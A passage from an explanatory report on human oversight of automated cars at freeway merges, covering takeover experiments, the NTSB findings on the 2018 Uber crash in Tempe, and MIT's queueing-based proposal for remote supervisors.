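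A person supervising the merge also can't be sure how the driver behind will respond. The supervisor can judge whether the car should start moving towards a gap, and an experienced driver may predict the response better than the software does. But the driver behind may respond half a second after the car starts to move, and by then a person or the software must be ready to continue the merge or abandon it.

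## Oversight by the person in the driving seat

A person in the driving seat who takes over for a merge, or steps in to correct one, has to understand the traffic around the car within seconds. Experiments show that most drivers can retake the controls in time, but there is much less evidence that they understand the traffic in time.

### Merging after a takeover

A merge is a likely point for a Level 3 system to hand control back to the driver. *Impact of take-over control mechanisms on merging operations of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Hazoor and colleagues, 2025) describes merging after a takeover as largely unexplored. The study put 30 drivers aged 23 to 38 in a simulator in Norway. The simulated car drove itself along a freeway and onto a curving ramp with a limit of 70 km/h. Five seconds, or 97 metres, before the acceleration lane began, a message and a warning sound alerted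 the driver to take over. The lane was 200 metres long, followed by a 90-metre taper, and joined a freeway with a limit of 110 km/h.

Each driver merged three times, taking control once by pressing a pedal, once by pressing a button on the steering wheel, and once by turning the wheel. *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) gives the takeover times for the same 30 people. The table combines the averages from the two papers.

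| Way of taking over | Request to takeover (s) | Start of lane to start of crossing (s) | Time to cross into freeway lane (s) | Average merging speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals | 1.40 | 3.39 | 2.10 | 78.6 |
| Button | 1.69 | 3.44 | 1.98 | 77.7 |
| Steering wheel | 2.38 | 3.13 | 2.25 | 76.7 |

Drivers began to cross with an average of about 130 metres of lane left, whichever way they had taken over. But individual drivers varied widely. Some crossed almost immediately, others waited more than nine seconds, and in three of the 90 runs the driver began to cross only after the acceleration lane had ended. Drivers who took over by steering turned the wheel further during the merge than those who used the pedals, and took slightly longer to cross than those who used the button. Karimi and colleagues suggest that steering demands more thought, though they didn't measure mental workload.

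The drivers merged slowly, at average speeds more than 30 km/h below the freeway limit, and their strongest acceleration on the lane averaged only about 0.8 metres per second squared. If a driver had crossed at 78 km/h and kept accelerating at that rate, a car coming up behind at the limit would have gained about 50 metres before their speeds matched. But the simulated freeway had no traffic that the drivers needed to fit between, so they had little reason to hurry.

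The experiment therefore shows how people handle a car after a takeover, but not which gaps they accept. It also had no fully manual runs, so the slow merges may reflect the automation, the simulator or the empty road. Karimi and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers who resumed control during a critical lane change braked and steered more abruptly than they needed to. Their experiment did not test whether the same happens at a busy ramp.

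### Choosing a gap while the car drives

*Analysing the Relation Between Gaze Location and Gap Acceptance Decisions* (van Niekerk, 2022) describes a master's thesis experiment at Delft University of Technology on how people judge gaps when they are watching an automated car. Twenty-six people saw videos of the view from an automated car on an on-ramp, with a freeway car approaching in the side mirror. They pressed one key to tell the automated car to merge ahead of the other car and another to make it wait, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each person saw each of 12 situations 30 times, and the analysis covers 24 of the participants.

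The other car started 20, 30 or 40 metres back and would draw level in either four or six seconds if both cars held their speed. The time affected people's decisions far more than the distance did. In van Niekerk's examples, the median participant accepted a six-second gap at least 93 per cent of the time and a four-second gap about 30 to 43 per cent of the time. Each person watched the same video 30 times, so a median of about a third means that many people gave different answers to the same scene. If a company asked such a person to approve merges, the decision would depend partly on who was watching and partly on chance.

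The thesis's statistical model also implies that people needed about 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to accept a gap and 1.8 to 2.1 seconds to refuse one. The automated car had 132 metres of ramp left at the start of each video, and in the versions where it travelled at 33 metres a second, it covered almost half of that, about 60 metres, during a typical refusal. When someone accepted a four-second gap, the other car was less than three seconds from drawing level by the time they pressed the key. The crossings in the Norwegian simulator took about two seconds.

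Few participants looked at the mirror when the video began, but after half a second about 90 per cent did. This fell to around half by the time they decided, as people checked the end of the ramp. Overall, participants spent about two-thirds of the time before a decision looking at the mirror, and this share was almost the same whether they accepted or refused the gap. The share of time spent looking at the mirror helped to predict the decision only in combination with the size of the gap, and adding it to the model raised the variation explained only from 46 to 47 per cent.

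A camera pointed at the driver can usefully show that they checked the mirror, but it may not show whether they judged the gap correctly. A driver who correctly judges a gap too small may look at it for just as long as one who wrongly judges it safe.

The experiment made the task easier than it would be on the road. Participants knew that a decision was coming, had only one other car to consider and faced no consequences for a bad merge. They also couldn't change their minds, whereas a real driver can when the gap starts to close. But they spent about an hour in a dark room repeating the same task, and van Niekerk thinks their attention probably faded, though the thesis includes no test of this.

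### Hands on the wheel and awareness of traffic

Takeover time is normally measured from the system's request to the moment the driver takes control. It doesn't include the time the driver needs to work out where the other cars are and how fast they are approaching, so a driver can take the wheel within a second and still not know that a truck is alongside.

An emergency in the second Karimi paper illustrates the difference. On the last run, the automated car came round a curve at 110 km/h and two crashed vehicles appeared in its lane, 150 metres ahead. The system asked the driver to take over about five seconds before the car would reach them. All but one of the 30 drivers took control within five seconds, but four hit the crashed vehicles, so at least three of those four had met the target for takeover time.

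How drivers took over also mattered more here. Ten drivers used each method, and three crashed with the button, one with the steering wheel and none with the pedals. Their average takeover times were 2.49, 2.00 and 1.04 seconds, respectively. Pressing the brake pedal to take over also starts to slow the car, whereas a driver who presses a button still has to choose and carry out a response. The exact ranking is uncertain with so few drivers, but a button press is clearly a poor measure of a driver's readiness.

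Karimi and colleagues had trained the drivers on each method shortly beforehand and gave them nothing else to do while the car drove itself. A driver reading messages or looking after a child would probably take longer. The drivers also knew the experiment was about taking over, which may have kept them more alert than on an ordinary journey.

A simple sum shows why a few extra seconds matter at a merge. Suppose a driver needs six seconds to take control, look around and become ready to choose a gap. This is an assumption, but a moderate one: an alert person might need 2.4 seconds to take over with the steering wheel and another two to judge a gap, although these tasks can overlap. At 30 metres a second, the car travels

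30 × 6 = 180 metres

in that time. If the request came at the start of the 200-metre lane in the Norwegian simulator, the driver would have 20 metres left, or two-thirds of a second. The acceleration lanes that Drew studied in Houston were about 76 to 113 metres long, so the car would have run out of lane before the driver was ready. A car entering at 20 metres a second would cover 120 metres in six seconds, which is still longer than any of the Houston lanes.

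The obvious solution is for the car to ask the driver to take over earlier. A merge is easier to plan for than most emergencies, because the system can find the ramp on a map. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza studied how drivers respond to takeover requests, including one issued 18 seconds before a possible collision. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 540 metres in that time, which is enough to bring the driver back well before the acceleration lane.

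An early request gives the driver time to get ready, but doesn't let them choose the gap early. If freeway traffic is moving 10 metres a second faster than the car on the ramp, it gains 180 metres in 18 seconds. The gap beside the car at the time of the request will be far ahead when the car merges. The driver still has to make the final judgement in the last few seconds, though they will have watched the traffic for longer.

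### The crash in Tempe

The best-known failure of oversight from the driving seat happened on a city street, not at a ramp. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. The following timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

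| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's classification of Herzberg | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
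| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | System starts to slow the car gently and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | (none) | Vasquez turns the wheel |

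The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed, so each change removed the evidence that she was moving across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her a goal, such as crossing the road, because she was not at a crosswalk. It could still predict that pedestrians away from crosswalks would cross if it tracked their movement continuously.

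When the software finally recognised the danger, it paused for one second before emergency braking. Uber had programmed this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the safety driver could take over, but the system didn't alert her when the pause began. If the braking Uber allowed couldn't prevent a collision after the pause, the system only sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

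When the delay began, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Tempe police estimated that it could slow at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, immediate braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made it much slower. Uber limited automatic braking to a gentler rate than this, and had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving.

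Uber required safety drivers to watch the road, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. Phone records show that Vasquez was streaming a television programme, which police identified as an episode of *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Video shows her looking down towards her phone for long periods during the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer just before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

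The alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact, far too late to help. Even the fastest takeover in the emergency Karimi and colleagues studied took almost half a second. But an attentive driver wouldn't have needed the alert. Someone who noticed Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 74 metres away, could have taken 2.5 seconds to react, braked fully and still stopped just in time. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

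The board found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of safety drivers and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber could review video of its drivers after a trip but rarely did. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019). Fortune also reports that the division testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

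State officials had supervised the company even less closely than it supervised its drivers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, and officials collected no information from developers to monitor safety. The NTSB listed the state transportation department's insufficient oversight as another contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

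### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

People tend to stop checking a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and describes Vasquez's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of it. The car had driven itself for 19 uneventful minutes before the crash and was on its second lap of a fixed route, so she had growing reason to expect no trouble.

Supervising merges gets harder as the system improves. Suppose a driver merges twice a day with a system that makes a serious mistake at one merge in 100. The driver will see a mistake every 50 days on average, which is often enough to keep them wary. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, the average rises to 500 days. The driver then has to watch just as closely for much longer to catch one mistake, and gets almost no practice at correcting them.

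This doesn't mean that improving the system makes merging more dangerous. If the probability of a mistake is f and the driver misses a proportion m of mistakes, the probability of an uncorrected mistake is

f × m

Suppose the system makes an unsafe choice in 1 in 100 merges (f) and the driver fails to correct 10 per cent of those choices (m). Then 1 in 1,000 merges has an uncorrected error. If f falls to 1 in 1,000 but drivers become less attentive and m rises to 50 per cent, the rate is 1 in 2,000. The system's error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, but the rate of uncorrected errors has only halved. A company that assumed its drivers would stay as alert as before would expect 1 in 10,000 and would overestimate safety by a factor of five. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured m for merges on public roads.

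The Tempe crash is strong evidence that a safety driver can fail in this way, but it can't show how often this happens. Vasquez watched a programme when her job was to watch the road, which is more serious than a lapse in concentration. An employer can reasonably forbid that and dismiss people who do it. However, Uber relied on one person's attention as its main protection in an emergency and made little effort to monitor it. A safety plan has to allow for some employees breaking the rules, especially when the work is monotonous and nobody is checking.

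This crash also differs from a merge in that Herzberg appeared without warning, on a stretch of road where the driver had no particular reason to expect to make a decision. A ramp comes at a known place, so a driver who has been inattentive can prepare for it. Loss of vigilance is probably a greater problem when another car cuts in unexpectedly on the freeway than when the system has announced a merge in advance.

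### The moral crumple zone

After a crash, the person who was supposed to be watching is an easy target for blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

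The criminal proceedings in Arizona largely followed this pattern. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had designed the system and set the driver's working conditions. The company faced no criminal penalty for the death. Prosecutors in Maricopa County had not decided whether to charge the driver, Vasquez, when Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) appeared that November. A grand jury there indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

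Vasquez is still an imperfect example of someone blamed for a system she couldn't control, because she had a working brake pedal and steering wheel and would probably have had time to use them if she had been watching. She chose to look at her phone instead. It is fair to hold her responsible for that, and a theory that treated every operator as a scapegoat would excuse negligence.

But she had no say in most of the decisions that made her inattention so dangerous. Others designed software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, disabled the Volvo's own braking, removed the second crew member and decided that the car should give no warning during the one-second delay. The case fits Elish's account to the extent that one person bore criminal responsibility while many shared control. The NTSB identified a wider set of causes, but its purpose was to prevent further accidents, and its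 rules bar it from assigning fault or blame.

A late takeover at a merge would be a clearer example. A system might drive onto a short ramp, find no gap and ask the driver to take over with two seconds of lane left. If the driver then grabbed the wheel and hit a car in the next lane, a simple crash record would correctly show that the human was driving at impact, but the system had already used up the distance the driver needed. To judge responsibility fairly, an investigator would need to know when the system asked the driver to take over, what gaps were available then and how much lane remained.

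### Helping the driver to supervise

Supporters of human oversight can reply that the Tempe crash shows what happens when a company does it badly. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, began to monitor drivers' attention in real time and kept the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking available while its own system drove. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying the object, and to brake even when it couldn't avoid a collision. The NTSB said the staffing and monitoring changes began to address the supervision failures.

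Real-time monitoring of the driver might have prevented the collision. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact. An alarm set to sound after two seconds would have gone off four seconds before impact. If she had then taken 2.4 seconds to take over and brake, the car would have had about 32 metres left, and it needed about 22 to stop with full braking. Such an alarm would also have sounded many times earlier in the trip, and a supervisor watching for repeated alarms could have ended the trip.

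The camera inside Uber's car already recorded where the driver was looking, so the main thing missing was a process for acting on the recording. Monitoring is a good way to catch a driver who isn't looking at the road at all, but it is worse at catching one who is watching the traffic while thinking about something else. The Delft experiment suggests that it also can't confirm whether a driver who looked in the mirror judged the gap correctly.

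Companies can also use trained safety drivers, as Waymo is again doing on freeways. These drivers can learn how a system tends to fail, work short shifts and answer to a supervisor. Training alone didn't prevent the Tempe crash, though. The NTSB ruled out Vasquez's licence, experience, knowledge of the system and fatigue as factors. A second crew member can share the work and notice when the first stops watching. Fortune reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was using two people per car. A two-person crew is practical for a test fleet, but it would make little sense for a taxi service meant to save the cost of a driver, and a private motorist has no second crew member.

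Another approach is to keep the driver doing part of the task, so that they never have to return to it from nothing. In shared control, the driver and the software act on the car together. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, propose a version for a car moving into a gap between two others. The car's acceleration is

u = u_H + u_A

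where u_H comes from the driver's use of the pedals and u_A is the software's correction. If the driver accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and the software adds 0.5, the car accelerates at 1.5.

The software models the driver as switching at random between two modes, one when the task feels easy and one when it feels difficult. It can't observe the mode directly, so it adjusts its correction to an estimate of the mode, allowing for wrong estimates. The aim is string stability, meaning that a change in one car's speed dies away as it passes to the cars behind instead of growing into a wave of braking. Wu and colleagues designed one controller that prioritizes stability and another that also adds a penalty for intervening, to leave more of the driving to the human.

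In simulations based on recorded traffic, the stability controller reduced speed disturbances and shortened lane changes. The lighter controller intervened less and gave a more comfortable ride, but lost some of both benefits. Compared with the control used by driver-assistance cars in another set of recordings, it changed lanes earlier but was slightly less stable. These results are promising for traffic flow, but no live driver took part, so they don't show that sharing the pedals keeps people alert or helps them notice a closing gap.

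The design also leaves out the choice of gap, which is the decision that matters most here. Wu and colleagues assume that a separate planner has already chosen which two cars to merge between and set a time limit for merging. The driver helps to adjust the speed. Their review mentions an earlier design that comes closer to including the choice of gap. It estimates critical gaps from recorded driving and uses them to divide authority between the driver and the software.

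Adding the driver's input to the software's can also make responsibility less clear. If the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared while the software accelerates at 1, the car slows at only 1. Limits on the software's input, u_A, can prevent it from overruling the driver, and a recording of both inputs could show afterwards what each had done. Without one, the driver could be blamed for a movement they had tried to resist.

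Carmakers already sell a simpler arrangement, in which the system drives and the human supervises. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise can change lanes on certain highways with the driver's hands off the wheel, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can also merge from a ramp. All three use a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. They count as driver assistance, so the driver remains responsible for the merge.

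A driver with that responsibility has very little time to intervene. In the Norwegian simulator, the car took about two seconds to cross the line, and drivers needed an average of 1.4 seconds to take over after a request, even by the fastest method. A driver who noticed a problem only when the front wheel touched the line, and took as long to respond, would not act until the car was more than halfway across. Supervising drivers can prevent a bad merge more reliably by checking the mirror before the car starts to move across. They can do this only if the system signals the move early enough and they are already watching.

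## A proposal for remote supervisors who take over at merges

A supervisor in the driving seat has little to do for most of a journey but has only a second or two to correct a bad merge. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, suggest moving supervisors to a remote centre and sharing them among many cars. Each supervisor would drive a car remotely only while it merged, then switch to another.

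The three engineers, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), borrowed the idea from air traffic control. In a 2023 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, they ask how many supervisors a fleet would need for a car that calls for one to almost always get one. The work is theoretical, and MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles* described remote supervision of high-speed driving as hypothetical at the time.

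### When a car calls for a human

Some ramps lead onto an empty road, where a supervisor would have nothing to do. Hickert and colleagues therefore call one only when a collision is physically possible within a short time. The merging car works out how far it could travel in t seconds at full acceleration:

d = vt + at²/2

It does the same for each freeway car approaching the merge point. A car's reachable zone is the stretch of road it could cover in that time. If the merge point lies within the zones of both the merging car and at least one freeway car, the merging car calls a supervisor, who keeps control until the merge is over. Hickert and colleagues set t at 5 to 8 seconds, the time people in an earlier experiment needed to take control safely.

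Suppose the merging car is travelling at 20 metres a second, freeway traffic is moving at 30, and either could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. In five seconds, the merging car could cover 125 metres and a freeway car 175. So the merging car calls a supervisor when it is within 125 metres of the merge point and a freeway car is within 175 metres of that point. If the time is eight seconds instead of five, the distances are 224 and 304 metres.

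This rule works without a prediction of how the driver behind will respond, because it allows for the worst that driver could do by accelerating. However, it also calls a human for many merges that would have gone smoothly.

### How many supervisors are enough

The number of supervisors needed depends on how often calls come and how long each one takes. Let λ be the number of calls an hour and μ the number that one supervisor could handle in an hour without a break. The ratio A = λ/μ is the load, the average number of supervisors who would be busy if every call were answered immediately.

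Let p(q) be the share of the time that exactly q supervisors are busy. New calls raise the number from q to q + 1 at a rate of λp(q). With q + 1 supervisors busy, each finishing at a rate of μ, the number falls back to q at a rate of (q + 1)μp(q + 1). Over a long period, these rates must be equal, so

p(q + 1) = p(q) × A/(q + 1)

Starting from zero and applying this step repeatedly gives p(q) = p(0) × A^q/q!. With k supervisors, the shares from p(0) to p(k) must add up to 1, which fixes p(0). If calls come at random, the share of calls that find everyone busy is the same as the share of the time that everyone is busy:

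P = (A^k/k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^k/k!)

This is the Erlang loss formula, which telephone engineers use to work out how often callers find every line busy. It suits a merge because a car on a ramp can't wait for the next free supervisor.

Suppose that a fleet makes 1,000 automated merges an hour, that 40 per cent of them trigger a call, and that a call takes 30 seconds on average. Hickert and colleagues use the same percentage and time in some of their calculations. The fleet makes 400 calls an hour, and one supervisor could handle 120, so the load is 400/120 = 3.33.

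| Supervisors | Calls missed | Average time between missed calls | Calls missed if demand triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 37 seconds | 65% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 4.5 minutes | 41% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 1.5 hours | 21% |
| 11 | 0.05% | 5 hours | 16% |
| 16 | 0.00004% | 9 months | 2.2% |

Four supervisors would have enough hours in total for all the work, but calls sometimes come close together, so they would miss almost a quarter of them. With eleven supervisors, each would be busy only about 30 per cent of the time but would still handle 36 merges an hour, each in a different car. A supervisor with that much practice is less likely to lose the skill than a safety driver who intervenes once in several months.

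The result depends heavily on demand, as the last column shows. If demand triples, a team of eleven supervisors misses one call every 18 seconds instead of one every five hours. Bringing the share of missed calls back to about 0.05 per cent would take 22 supervisors.

The formula works for any load because missed calls leave the system instead of waiting. Hickert and colleagues say it requires λ to be less than μ, which would rule out this example and most of their own, but that condition applies to a queue with one server, where waiting calls could pile up without limit. They acknowledge that their assumed distribution of call lengths is unrealistic because it includes merges that take almost no time. This matters little, since the share of missed calls in this kind of system depends on the average call length, not on how the lengths are distributed.

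A more serious limitation is that what Hickert and colleagues call reliability, 1 − P, measures only the share of calls for which a supervisor is free. A car whose call is missed may still merge safely by itself, and a supervisor who answers may mishandle the merge. Suppose that supervisors are available for 99.9999 per cent of calls but mishandle one merge in 10,000. For every missed call, there would be about 100 mishandled merges. Hickert and colleagues acknowledge that safety in their system depends on human performance, but they don't model that performance.

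### What cooperation between cars adds

Supervisors would miss fewer calls if more of them were hired or if cars called them less often. Hickert and colleagues find that automated cars already on the freeway could help reduce the number of calls. They compare three kinds of car. An unconnected automated car exchanges no messages with others, so a merging car has to allow for everything it might do, as it would for a human driver. A connected car transmits its planned path, so the zone the merging car must avoid shrinks from everywhere the connected car could be to where it will be, which is about one car's length plus any safety margin. A cooperative car also changes speed to make room, which holds back the human drivers behind it.

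To calculate the effect, they model the freeway as a single-lane ring with cars spread along it at random. Let the ring have length 1, let d be the length of a human driver's reachable zone, and let S be the number of cooperative cars. A human-driven car at distance h from the merge point is a threat only if h is less than d and no cooperative car is in between. The probability that all S cooperative cars are further away than h is (1 − h)^S. Adding this up for every h between 0 and d gives the probability that a given human-driven car triggers a call:

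[1 − (1 − d)^(S + 1)] / (S + 1)

If d is 0.1, five cooperative cars reduce the result from 0.1 to 0.078, or by 22 per cent. If human drivers tend to bunch up behind the cooperative cars, the reduction is 44 to 48 per cent, depending on how the remaining drivers are spread.

These reductions have a large effect on missed calls. By the loss formula, 16 supervisors with a load of 6.67 miss 0.09 per cent of calls. Halving the load to 3.33 cuts that by a factor of more than 2,000, to 0.00004 per cent. In one of Hickert and colleagues' scenarios, where 30 per cent of cars are automated, a team covers 99.9999 per cent of calls if the cars cooperate and just over 90 per cent if they don't. According to MIT News, the cooperative case has one supervisor for every 47 automated cars.

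Each unconnected automated car added to the road therefore adds merges to supervise, and the team has to grow. Cars that cooperate also make other merges easier, so each supervisor can handle more cars as cooperating cars become more common. This is the paper's most original result, and it is a good reason to invest in communication between cars before hiring more supervisors.

However, it depends on how the cooperative cars affect the traffic behind them. The model lets the cooperative car nearest the merge point slow down or even stop, and assumes that it does so gently enough for following drivers to respond. How gently it can slow down depends on how early it starts. A car travelling at 30 metres a second, 600 metres from the merge point, can arrive two seconds later than planned by slowing at a barely noticeable 0.25 metres per second squared. If it started 175 metres away, it would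 have to brake at about 2 metres per second squared and would arrive at half its original speed.

A car that stops on a freeway is a serious hazard. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) reports a simulation in which a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes to a standstill in front of a human driver. In the situations selected for the test, the following car hit it up to 86 per cent of the time if its driver took 2.5 seconds to react. When the car in front braked half as hard, the figure was 37 per cent, or 19 per cent if the driver reacted in 2 seconds. A cooperative car would not need to brake so suddenly, but the following driver would be just as surprised to see it stop for no visible reason. In the MIT model, such a stop counts as a success because it prevents a call.

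### Eighteen cars per supervisor

Hickert and colleagues also roughly estimate staffing if supervisors handled every merge and the cars gave no help. A freeway trip of 15 miles at 50 mph takes 18 minutes. If each trip includes one merge and each merge takes a supervisor a full minute, one person could serve 18 cars. Only about a third of the miles driven in the United States are on freeways, so one person could serve roughly three times as many cars if the fleet also drove elsewhere. The paper gives this higher figure as 52 in one place and 66 in another.

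Hickert and colleagues say the estimate assumes that tasks arrive one after another without gaps or overlaps. Under their loss formula, one supervisor with 18 cars has a load of 1 and would miss half of all calls, while a hundred supervisors sharing 1,800 cars would still miss about 8 per cent. Eighteen cars would therefore keep a supervisor fully occupied, and a safe number per supervisor would be lower.

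### A simulation of three California counties

The ring road leaves out much of what makes merging difficult. It has one lane, so no driver can change lanes to make room for the merging car or move into its path. Traffic flows freely and cars are equally likely to be anywhere on the ring, so the model excludes congestion around busy ramps. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) replaced the ring with a simulation of interstate highways in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties.

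They used vehicle counts from California's road sensors for Wednesday 1 August 2018 to reconstruct a day of traffic at 1,097 merge points, including ramps and places where a lane ends. A car called a supervisor under the same rule as before, with t set to 5 seconds. Cooperative cars moved into the next lane when there was space, which avoids most of the problem with stopping. The table gives the largest number of supervisors needed at any one time that day, assuming a quarter of all cars were automated.

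| County | One supervisor per car for the whole trip | Every merge | Only merges that trigger a call | The same, with cooperative cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 5,067 | 38 | 32 | 25 |
| Orange | 3,406 | 42 | 24 | 24 |
| San Bernardino | 3,400 | 46 | 22 | 20 |

Hickert and colleagues emphasise that their system needs over 99 per cent fewer supervisors than assigning one to each car. Nearly all of that saving comes from supervising only merges and trusting the car for the rest of the trip. In Los Angeles, this cuts the number of supervisors from 5,067 to 38, and the reachability rule and cooperation together cut it to 25. The main finding is therefore that merges take up very little of a trip, however the calls are triggered.

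Cooperation mattered more when automated cars were common. With 75 per cent of cars automated, it reduced the peak number of supervisors in Los Angeles from 67 to 38. Average traffic speed never fell by more than about 3 per cent. The researchers also calculated how many "nines" of reliability cooperation would add with the same staff. An extra nine, such as going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, means a tenth as many missed calls. The reported gain averaged 3.67 nines, but it was only one nine with a quarter of cars automated, the stage that would come first, compared with four with half automated and six with three-quarters.

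The simulation also tests how often cars would call. With 1,200 freeway cars an hour at 30 metres a second, a zone of 175 metres is empty only about 14 per cent of the time if the cars are spaced at random. At least 86 per cent of merges would therefore trigger a call, rather than 40 per cent. The figure would fall to 40 per cent only if the lane carried about 315 cars an hour. If 86 per cent of merges in the worked example triggered a call, eleven supervisors would miss about 5 per cent of calls. The county results also show that the rule saves the most work where traffic is light and merging is easy. With a quarter of cars automated and none connected, the average number of busy supervisors in Los Angeles was 81 per cent of the number needed to supervise every merge, compared with 60 per cent in Orange County and 38 per cent in San Bernardino.

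The supervisor counts are also probably too low. The simulation counts a supervisor as busy only while a car meets the conditions for a call, and it leaves out breaks and time between tasks. If a merge met the conditions for six seconds and the supervisor needed another six to get ready and hand back control, the load would double. Each peak also comes from a single ordinary weekday, with no major storm or emergency.

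### When everyone calls at once

Larger teams are more efficient because busy periods in one place can coincide with quiet periods in another. Three separate fleets like the one in the worked example would need eleven supervisors each, or 33 in total, but a combined team of 22 would miss about the same share of calls. In Hickert and colleagues' California simulation, combining the three counties' teams reduced the number of supervisors needed by 25 per cent at 90 per cent reliability and by 37 per cent at 99.9999 per cent.

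That saving depends on cars calling independently. Heavy rain, a big sports event or a fault in a software update could make cars across the region call at once, and a combined team has fewer people to respond. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives the extreme example of a United States where all driving is automated. A staff sized for normal demand would have 19,072 remote drivers, but a large emergency could produce 147,000 simultaneous requests. A power outage in San Francisco later caused a smaller surge of requests from Waymo's cars.

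The normal staffing estimate in that paper comes from a related formula, Erlang C, in which callers wait until someone is free. A parked car can wait, but in a surge many cars on ramps would have to go ahead without help or stop. A company could reduce the danger by keeping cars off freeways when most of its supervisors are busy, but neither MIT paper models this.

### Five seconds' notice

An available supervisor still has to take control in time. Hickert and colleagues estimate that a merge occupies a supervisor for 15 to 60 seconds, including the time needed to understand the scene and take control. But the car alerts the supervisor only when a collision could be 5 to 8 seconds away, which is roughly how long the person needs just to take over.

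In the California paper, Hickert and colleagues defend a five-second limit. They cite a review of 129 studies in which more than 80 per cent of average takeover times were under five seconds, and a report that Cruise's remote staff answered 98 per cent of requests within three seconds. But most of those takeover times come from people already sitting in the car, and a remote supervisor who has answered a request may not yet be ready to drive. Hickert and colleagues also argue that cars rarely accelerate as hard as they can, so a supervisor would have considerably more than five seconds in practice.

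In the example above, holding speed adds little time. The merging car calls the supervisor 125 metres from the merge point. At a steady 20 metres a second, it arrives in 6.25 seconds, only 1.25 seconds later than at full acceleration. A supervisor who needed five seconds to take over would have 1.25 seconds left to choose a gap and get into position. One who needed eight would not be ready by the time the car reached the merge point. In either case, the software would have controlled the approach and largely determined which gaps were still available.

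The obvious remedy is to call the supervisor earlier, as with a driver in the car. But a rule based on reachable zones would then be of little use, because almost any car nearby could reach the merge point in 20 seconds. The fleet would have to call a supervisor for nearly every merge, and each call would last longer. If all 1,000 merges an hour in the worked example led to calls, and each call took 45 seconds instead of 30, the load would rise from 3.33 to 12.5. The company would then need 26 supervisors instead of 11 to keep missed calls at or below about 0.05 per cent. This is a more realistic estimate of the staff the proposal requires, and the company may still be able to afford it, since those 26 people would supervise 1,000 merges an hour.

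Better forecasts of which cars will need help could reduce that drawback. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses short data messages from cars to identify which ones are likely to need an operator's attention and to explain the situation quickly. This could give supervisors more time to prepare, but at a ramp the system would still have to predict other drivers' behaviour, which the reachability rule was designed to avoid.

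### Driving with a delay

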